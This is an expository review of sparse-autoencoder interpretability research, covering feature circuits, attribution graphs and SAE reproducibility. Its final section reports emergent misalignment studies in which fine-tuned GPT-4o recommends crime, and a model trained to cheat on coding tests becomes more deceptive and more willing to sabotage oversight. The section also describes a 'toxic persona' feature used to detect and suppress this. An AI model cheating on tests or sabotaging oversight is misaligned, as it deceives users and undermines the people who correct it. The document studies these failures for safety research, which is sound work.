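Circuits can also show that what looks like one behaviour has several parts. The team automatically grouped texts on which Pythia-70M makes similar predictions, then built a circuit for each group. In one group, the model continues patterns such as "A3 … A" with "4". Some features in that circuit detect a specific earlier pattern and copy its number, and another promotes the next number in a sequence.

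*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows why subject–verb agreement is a favourable test. A researcher can patch a component's value from the altered sentence's run into the original sentence's run, or the reverse. The two effects differ if the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and they can differ more when the two runs' activations are further apart. Subject–verb pairs differ by only one word. Rankings of attention heads by the two effects had a correlation of 0.996 on these pairs, but only 0.15 on the name-completion task in GPT-2 medium. A node's score may therefore be much less stable on prompts that differ more.

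They also found that faithfulness cannot always be read as a percentage. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit for name completion lowered the right name's logit lead by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Without the circuit, the remaining heads on balance pushed the model towards the wrong name, so the formula above would give them a faithfulness of about −0.3.

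### Removing features from a biased classifier

A circuit is more convincing if someone can use it to change a model in a way they predicted. Marks and colleagues tried this with a classifier that had learned to rely on the wrong cue. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by recognising gender alone. The team built a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's predictions and read the texts on which each feature fired. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated words, and ablated those 55. They call this method SHIFT.

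They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
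| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining on the same biased data, the edited classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. People also judged well which features to ablate. When the team instead used the balanced set to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions, ablating those gave the same accuracy on profession as ablating the human-chosen features, but lower accuracy for the worst group (62.9%).

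The task may have been too easy to show that the method works in general. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, notes that ten of the 55 features came from the SAE directly after the embedding, where each vector still represents a single token without context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the other 45. The reply also reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training, which needs no SAE, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group with a classifier that read an earlier layer. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave 86.5%.

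The experiment therefore shows that people can find and remove features for gendered words, but not that they could remove a more abstract concept that the model computes over several layers, such as an answer's tendency to please the reader. SHIFT still has an advantage over deleting words, because a researcher must already suspect a gender bias to know which words to delete, while a circuit can reveal a bias nobody had thought of.

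### In-context learning in a larger model

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The paper studies how the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should write "slow".

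The original method didn't work on these prompts without changes. The team defined a node as a feature at one type of token, such as the arrows or the answers, since the same few types recur throughout the prompt. They computed the metric over every pair except the first, because when they used only the final answer, features that copy earlier text outweighed those that perform the task. They set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average. They also limited the search to layers 10 to 17 of 18, since attribution was less accurate in earlier layers. The circuits therefore begin more than halfway through the model and can't show how it first forms a representation of the task from the words of the examples.

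Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to disable several hundred features to damage performance badly, while Marks and colleagues had needed only a few. One likely reason is redundancy, since Kharlapenko's team often found several competing features with the same function. The circuits were still specific to their tasks. When the team ablated a task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, performance on other tasks mostly remained intact, except on closely related ones such as translation into another language.

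Two groups of features stood out. Task-detection features fire where an example has just been completed, with 97% of their activity on the answer tokens. Task-execution features fire just before the model produces an answer, with 90% of their activity on the arrow tokens. In ordinary text such as "hot and cold", the execution feature for antonyms fires on "and".

The team tested the link between detection and execution features by ablating the detection features and measuring how active the execution features were, keeping the attention patterns fixed. For most tasks, the matching execution feature became much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. This test gives stronger evidence of a link than a gradient does, because the team changed one feature and observed the other.

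A later study, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated sets of in-context-learning features while leaving the reconstruction error in place. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the SAE and the task. The controls were random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly, a closer match than in the experiment on stories. The wide range suggests that the amount of a mechanism that a feature set captures depends heavily on the SAE.

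### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a similar graph, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the model's MLPs with these transcoders, add error terms so that the output on that prompt exactly matches the original, and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run.

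With these parts frozen, features affect each other linearly. An edge's weight is the source feature's activity times a fixed number, and a feature's total input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. In one example, a small model has to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initial letters to a feature that promotes "DAG". Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes but reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.

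Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. A graph can also match the original output and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the real model and checked whether other features responded as the graph predicted. They found broad agreement, with some deviations.

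### Features near the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested another assumption behind such graphs, that an intervention leaves the set of active features unchanged. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest encoder scores, trained on Pythia models. Zeroing one feature and recomputing the SAE at the next layer changed that SAE's set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases.

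For example, suppose an SAE allows only one active feature and has feature A with direction (1, 0) and feature B with direction (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, let a feature's score be how far the activation extends along its direction. For the activation (2.1, 1.0), A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.06, so A is active. If zeroing a feature in the previous layer moves the activation to (2.0, 1.1), A's score falls to 2.0 and B's rises to 2.08, so B replaces A. A's coefficient drops from 2.1 to 0 and B's rises from 0 to 2.08, although neither score changed by more than 0.1.

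A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it gives A a coefficient of 2.0 and leaves B at zero. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then selects the top k again. A feature's margin is how much its score must change for the feature to enter or leave the selection.

Li measured the error in the predicted coefficient changes relative to the size of the true changes. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, selecting again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, and it helped on the other four pairs too. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the standard graph's error was only 0.075, because a ReLU coefficient rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping. Marks and colleagues used this older kind of SAE, so their circuits should have less of this error.

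Better predictions of the coefficients did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's predictions of the change in this preference were off by an average of 0.285 logits, and the standard graph's by 0.146. Predicting no change was off by an average of 0.237.

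Both results can be true because the reconstruction error changes too. Li's test replaced the coefficients but kept the error from before the intervention. In the example, that error is (2.1, 1.0) − (2.1, 0) = (0, 1.0), and adding it to each prediction gives the following activations.

| Case | Coefficients of A and B | Activation passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 2.1 and 0 | (2.1, 1.0) |
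| After it, in the real model | 0 and 2.08 | (2.0, 1.1) |
| Predicted with the old selection | 2.0 and 0 | (2.0, 1.0) |
| Predicted by selecting again | 0 and 2.08 | (1.25, 2.66) |

Selecting again gives exactly the right coefficients but a badly wrong activation. When B replaces A in the real model, the error also changes, which cancels most of the jump. Keeping the old selection gives nearly the right activation, although its coefficients are wrong.

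The same thing happened in the real SAEs, though less strongly than in the example. The features that entered or left the selection produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. When Li put the exact new coefficients back in with the old error, the predictions were still off by 0.269 logits. The inaccuracy therefore comes mostly from leaving out the change in the error, and predicting the coefficients better would not fix it.

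To find which features an intervention switches on, a researcher should select features again or rerun the model. Li found rerunning faster for the 48 interventions at a typical position. But a feature that switches on may reflect only a small change in the activation, so it is weak evidence of a large effect on the output. Li tested effects on the output with one task and one pair of SAEs, so the standard graph's advantage in that test may not hold for other tasks or SAEs.

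### Whether single effects add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of features simply add together. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They removed random subsets of these features, kept the rest of the activation unchanged (including the reconstruction error), and recorded a metric such as the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one. They did this for 384 subsets per prompt, using 256 to fit a model of the effects and 128 to test it.

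The simplest model gives each feature i a fixed weight θᵢ and adds up the weights of the features in the subset S that remains:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variance in g that the best additive model does not explain. For example, if either of two features is enough to produce an output of 1, the outputs for neither, one, the other and both are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The best additive model gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. Its mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the residual is one third. Adding a term for the pair removes the residual.

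In real models the residual was usually far smaller. Across six tasks in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the median at a fairly late layer ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up weights explained over 90% of the variance. At the earliest layers tested, the median was higher, between 0.11 and 0.32, probably because more of the model's computation was still to come. The additive ranking of unseen subsets was already good, with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs of features improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and task and raised the average correlation to 0.996.

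Ma and colleagues also tested whether SAE features are better units for this purpose than arbitrary directions. They rotated the 16 features' contributions into new directions that spanned the same space and had the same total. The SAE features had a lower residual in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral, the difference was large for subject–verb agreement (0.022 against 0.120) but very small for comparing numbers (0.065 against 0.066).

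Even when the residual is low, ablating each feature alone and adding up the effects can give the wrong total, because the fitted weights are averages over many subsets. In the two-feature example, each weight is 0.5, yet ablating either feature alone changes nothing. The additive model also predicted the wrong direction of change from the intact model for 5% to 13% of unseen subsets, depending on the model and task. All 16 features in the main experiment came from the same layer and token, so it didn't test combinations of features from different layers, such as those in feature circuits.

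Effects were much less additive when the team steered with features from several layers at once. They took 16 published steering features, each from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its ranking of unseen combinations correlated at only 0.59 with the true ranking. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left 39% of the variance unexplained. Someone who tunes steering features one at a time therefore also has to test them together.

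## Whether a causal feature holds across prompts and dictionaries

Each test so far used a single SAE. The result of an ablation is still a fact about the model, because subtracting a given vector from given activations has the same effect whichever SAE supplied the vector. But the SAE determined which vector to subtract and at which tokens, and a different SAE might have given a different vector or different tokens. Saying that "the model has a feature that causes X" therefore claims more than a single ablation shows, because it implies that the effect would persist with other prompts and other SAEs.

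| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Feature, SAE and model | The feature's effect depends on context |
| The SAE's training seed | Model, data and SAE design | The feature belongs to one training run |
| The SAE family | Model | The feature depends on how someone built the SAE |
| The model | The concept | The mechanism belongs to one model |

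### The same feature on different prompts

Ablating a feature always changes the activation along the feature's decoder direction, but later layers transform that change in ways that depend on the rest of the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures the effect on the model's output by ablating single features of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each, recording how every token's logit changes, and comparing the directions of these changes. If a feature acted like one reusable direction, the logit changes would all point roughly the same way.

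Very few features had one consistent direction. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier pattern. Of 239 pointer-like features (counted separately for each task and SAE), three had one consistent direction and three varied within a few dimensions. Of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction, but 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some low-dimensional pattern. Most of the other features fitted none of the patterns tested, so the counts depend on how strict the tests were.

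A feature can be causally important even if its effects on the logits point in different directions across prompts. Suppose the correct answer is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and ablating a copying feature lowers the correct answer's logit by 2 in each. The changes to the "apple" and "car" logits are (−2, 0) in the first prompt and (0, −2) in the second, which are at right angles. The feature may well help the model copy, even though it doesn't promote "apple" in general. A causal claim should therefore name the effect that stays the same across prompts. For a pointer-like feature, that effect is unlikely to be a change in the logit of any particular word, which is also a reason to doubt that steering with one fixed vector can control copying.

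Liu and Deng work out a feature's role without prompts, using weights that are the same for every input. They multiply the feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find the input words that would activate it. They also pass its decoder direction through the next layer's attention weights to see whether the feature changes which positions a token attends to or how much attention the token receives. A feature can do either without matching any recognisable word, so a description based on the examples that activate it most could miss its role.

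Liu and Deng then ablated features identified from the weights as attention specialists, and compared them with other features that fired at the same position. For features that change where their position attends, the effect on attention was typically 43 to 2,161 times larger than for the comparison features. For features that attract attention to their position, it was 9 to 37 times larger. But they tested each feature on the prompt where it fired most strongly. The weights predict a real effect on those prompts, but its size on ordinary prompts is unknown.

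### Splitting and absorption

A feature's effect can also vary between prompts because of feature splitting, in which an SAE learns several narrow features in place of a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, and notes that larger SAEs split more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing general category may be the one the model uses. In that case, no single SAE feature corresponds to the cause.

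Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature exists, but it doesn't fire on some examples because a more specific feature fires instead. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own feature.

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) shows for a simple case. The model represents "female name" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "Lily", so the activation on "Lily" is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both, with coefficients of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "Lily" feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation alone with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Ablating the female-name feature then does nothing on "Lily", although the model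 still represents "Lily" as a female name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes another variant, sharding, in which several features share nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, one might respond to colour in one grammatical role and another to colour elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends searching for duplicates by looking for features with similar decoder directions, and suggests that firing together can serve as extra evidence. Sharded features would fail this second check, which makes duplicates harder to identify. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 21.5% of the pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions.

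Splitting also affects how many causal features a researcher finds. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared SAEs of seven sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the largest with 64 times as many features as the smallest. The number of features that fired regularly grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose attribution exceeded a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The number above the threshold dipped in the SAE with 65,536 features. Sarkar and Deka suspect that important features had split into halves that each fell below the threshold, but their evidence is only indirect. Either way, the number of "causal features" found in a layer depends on the size of the SAE.

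### What redundancy does to a claim of necessity

Two SAEs for the same model can split the same information among different numbers of features, so ablating one feature can remove different amounts of it. Suppose an activation contains 3 units along a direction that identifies the word "triangle". One SAE represents this with a single feature whose coefficient is 3. Another uses three features with nearly the same direction and a coefficient of 1 each. Ablating one feature removes all of the information in the first case and a third of it in the second. Finding that one of the three features is unnecessary therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the information.

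Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its variants, because the corresponding feature is relatively easy to find in another SAE. They searched 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families: GemmaScope (grouped with an earlier GPT-2 set), LlamaScope and a community-made BatchTopK set. They then ablated the single-word features at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE family, 208 layers in all. In 178 of those layers, this lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength did.

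That is good evidence that the features contribute, but weak evidence that they are necessary, because the median drop was below 0.03 logits in six of the seven combinations. The measure is also odd. The team took the logit at the positions where the feature fired, so for "triangle" it mostly measures how likely the model is to write "triangle" again right after the first.

Cho and colleagues tested for redundancy by multiplying the ablated activation by the unembedding matrix and checking where the word ranked. With LlamaScope features, the word's rank was within twice its earlier value in 96% to 98% of cases. The figure was 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models, 91% for GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B, and 68% for BatchTopK. They call this recovery, but they measured it at the layer they had edited, before any later layer could respond, so the word kept its rank because the rest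 of the activation still pointed towards it.

They attribute the gap to the SAE family, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the family from that of the model, because they used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and never on Gemma. The two families they compared on the same models, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, had almost equal recovery rates for 627 pairs of features matched by word (65.6% and 67.5%). The Llama result is also hard to explain by redundancy alone, because ablating those features lowered the final logit by a median of 0.37, more than in any other combination.

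The matched pairs show that the size of an effect depends on the SAE. Ablation changed the word's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK features and 196 with GemmaScope features. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al" lowered the logit by 0.38 in one SAE and 2.72 in the other. These may not be the same feature, since the first was labelled "the word et" and the second was labelled as the abbreviation "et al." The two SAE families agreed much better on code and mathematical terms than on common function words.

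Changing only how many features may be active gives the clearest evidence that the SAE itself creates redundancy. With TopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 when 25 features could be active and by 0.036 when 100 could. Each feature appears less necessary when more features contribute to the logit. JumpReLU SAEs did not show this trend.

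This kind of redundancy differs from the backup components described earlier, which exist in the model whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Even these can easily be misidentified. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that, in the name-completion task, some apparent repair after an ablation comes from heads that were already pushing in the opposite direction in the intact model. To find out whether redundancy comes from the SAE, a researcher can ablate all the features with similar directions together. If the behaviour then disappears, the model depended on the information, and the SAE had spread it across those features.

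### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

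The missing 70% could be noise, or the SAEs could be representing the same information in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature there. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these rarely reappearing features only to about 8%.

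Removing the reproducible features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many irreproducible ones, a ratio chosen because irreproducible features fire less often. The irreproducible features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Measuring reproducibility also revealed a failure that automatic descriptions missed. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few features were reproducible, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

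Even irreproducible features carry some signal, since those from different SAEs can span nearly the same space. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no match, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one SAE's irreproducible features spanned nearly the same space as another's. They saw the same pattern with artificial data, where SAEs reliably recovered separate features but mixed up those that shared a two-dimensional space.

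### Whether an effect carries over to another SAE

Two features that point in the same direction may not have the same effect, because they can fire at different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether effects match in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature with the closest one in an SAE trained from another seed, ablated each separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the change from ablating the original feature.

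The share of pairs that passed was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. When Li shuffled the pairs, none of 4,608 passed. So causal effects carry over from one SAE to another far more often than they would by chance, but a researcher can't assume that a particular one will.

Li also found a cheap way to predict the result, from what the two features add to the activations at the edited layer. The relative squared difference between these contributions is

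1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the features' coefficients agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.95, r is 1 and ρ is 0.8, the difference is 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25. Raising ρ to 0.95 reduces it to about 0.20. Features with almost the same direction can therefore fail because they fire on different tokens. This rule mispredicted at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Its errors included a pair that looked similar at the edited layer but had clearly different effects on the output.

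If the cause is a group of features, one feature in the first SAE should correspond to several in the second. Li tested this by fitting a weighted mix of all the second SAE's features to the contribution of each feature in the first. In the worst setting, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345. The remaining matches probably fail because the features fire at different times, since a mix can reach any direction in a shared space.

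Ablating a whole group of features in each SAE should be a less strict test. In the example with three directions, zeroing all three features removes the same part of the activation in either SAE. The in-context-learning ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, described earlier, allow this comparison because they used the same selection rule on three SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer. The results from all three support the claim that this layer carries information the tasks need, although accuracy on one task fell by 29 percentage points with one SAE and 82 with another.

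Other researchers try to make the SAEs themselves more consistent. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over several features, to reduce splitting and absorption. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After brief training, this SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Their ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

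Greater agreement between SAEs makes results easier to repeat, but it can't show that the model uses those features. SAEs that start from the same pool will resemble each other partly because they share it. Features that reappear in SAEs without a shared pool are better evidence, but they still need a test like Li's before a causal claim about one SAE can be applied to another.

### From one model to another

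Comparing features across models is harder still, because the models' activations have different dimensions and researchers can't compare feature directions directly. Cho and colleagues compared the features' written descriptions instead, and found a similar description in Gemma for 24% of GPT-2's single-word features. They didn't test whether the matched features have the same effects.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ran a causal test on Geneformer and scGPT, two models that learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Kendiukhov trained TopK SAEs on both and labelled features using databases of known biological processes. For each of 50 labelled features per model, Kendiukhov ablated the feature and divided the change in the output for genes that matched its label by the change for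 all other genes.

The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer. In scGPT it was 0.98, which means no specific effect. 60% of Geneformer's features had a ratio above 2, and none of scGPT's did. This doesn't show that scGPT's features lack specific effects, because the two models' inputs were not comparable. scGPT needs a number for each gene's activity, and Kendiukhov had not saved those numbers, so the test gave every gene a value of 1. The model therefore received cells unlike any real one, which may have hidden specific effects. Repeating the test with the real values would help show whether scGPT's features have them.

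Even Geneformer's result is about the model, not cells. Kendiukhov also used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed individual genes. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases, but only three of the 48 suppressed genes known to regulate others produced feature changes that matched the genes they regulate.

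## Features behind misaligned and over-agreeable answers

Researchers have also used SAE features to study emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues gave it this name in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and it began to behave badly on prompts that had nothing to do with code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model answered "Rob a bank", followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

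*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training on correct answers did not cause it. Reinforcement learning also caused it in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the team suspected that training drew on something the model already represented.

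### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

They looked for it with model diffing, which compares feature activity in two related models. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 64 features active at each token, and applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Because they used one SAE for both models, they didn't have to match features between two SAEs. This assumes that the features keep their meaning, which is plausible after a short fine-tuning run.

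To measure misalignment, they used 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The search then had four steps:

1. They ran both models on the 44 prompts and averaged each feature's coefficient over the tokens, leaving out the system message. They subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
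2. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and took the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each candidate, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept the ten strongest features and also subtracted them from the misaligned models.
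4. They interpreted the ten features from the texts on which each fired most strongly and the words each promoted.

The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by rise in activity. None of the nine features above it made the final list of ten, and six of those ten had ranked below 200th. The rise in activity was useful for making a shortlist but was a poor predictor of which shortlisted features had strong effects.

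### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In web text, it fires on quotes from war criminals, fictional villains and other morally dubious characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. It fires especially on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak coefficient separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or mockery.

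Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o steered it to answer in the style of a comically evil character. When the steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

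No single feature explains all the bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it give more false information, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction.

The team also investigated why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen the toxic persona feature, which represents villains. They steered the original model with this feature and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. Its loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Training on bad advice lowers the same loss, so it would tend to strengthen the feature. The feature also affects answers on other subjects, which would explain why the misalignment extends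 to them.

### An early warning

The toxic persona feature can become more active before any misalignment is visible. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or when 75% of the code was. The feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained on coding answers that cheat on tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but in other evaluations it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

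The feature does not detect every problem. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets made the model both incoherent and somewhat misaligned, yet barely activated the feature. The team also knew which feature to watch because they had already found it in misaligned models, but a developer looking for an unknown problem would not know which one to watch.

They therefore repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading descriptions of the top 100 could have noticed them. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and confirming a suspicion by steering still requires a way to measure the bad behaviour. The ranking would probably be less useful after a long and varied training run, which would change many more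 features.

### Features that weaken

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post, examines the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activity fell the most. Many of those that best restored good behaviour relate to answering questions or giving advice. The most effective one, which the post calls the "assistant persona" feature, also had the largest drop in activity. It fires most strongly on the marker that opens each assistant turn. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while the other restoring features increased incoherence.

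Suppressing these features in the original model usually caused little misalignment. The post therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona and sarcasm features as active drivers. Strengthening the assistant persona feature is enough to stop the bad behaviour, but weakening the feature doesn't seem to be enough to cause that behaviour. It is less clear whether the feature's decline contributes at all. The steering vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, which may be far more than the feature lost in fine-tuning.

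### Choosing features by attribution

Ranking features by their change in activity can miss important causes that hardly change and rank highly features that change a lot without affecting the behaviour. It also requires a second, well-behaved model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid these problems by comparing a good and a bad answer from the same model to the same prompt.

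Let a_t be the activation at token t of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d_i the decoder direction of feature i. Let g_t be the gradient, with respect to a_t, of the model's loss on one of the answers. The attribution for replacing the activation's component along d_i with its average, measured as a rise in this loss, is

δ_i,t = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i).

A positive value means that the feature made the answer more likely. They average δ over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good answer's value from the bad answer's, and average the result over many pairs. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. For one pair, the difference is therefore

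Δ_i = −(average over t of ((g_t,bad − g_t,good) · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)).

A feature scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and favours the bad answer over the good one. Suppose a feature's activation at a token is 3 above its average, and the gradients along its direction are −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. Its attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Another feature's activation is 5 above its average, and its gradient is −0.3 for both answers, perhaps because it supports writing in English. Its attribution is 1.5 for both, so the difference is zero.

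The estimate makes the same straight-line assumption as ordinary attribution. It also uses the activation's component along d_i instead of the SAE's coefficient, so it can credit one feature for the activity of another whose direction overlaps.

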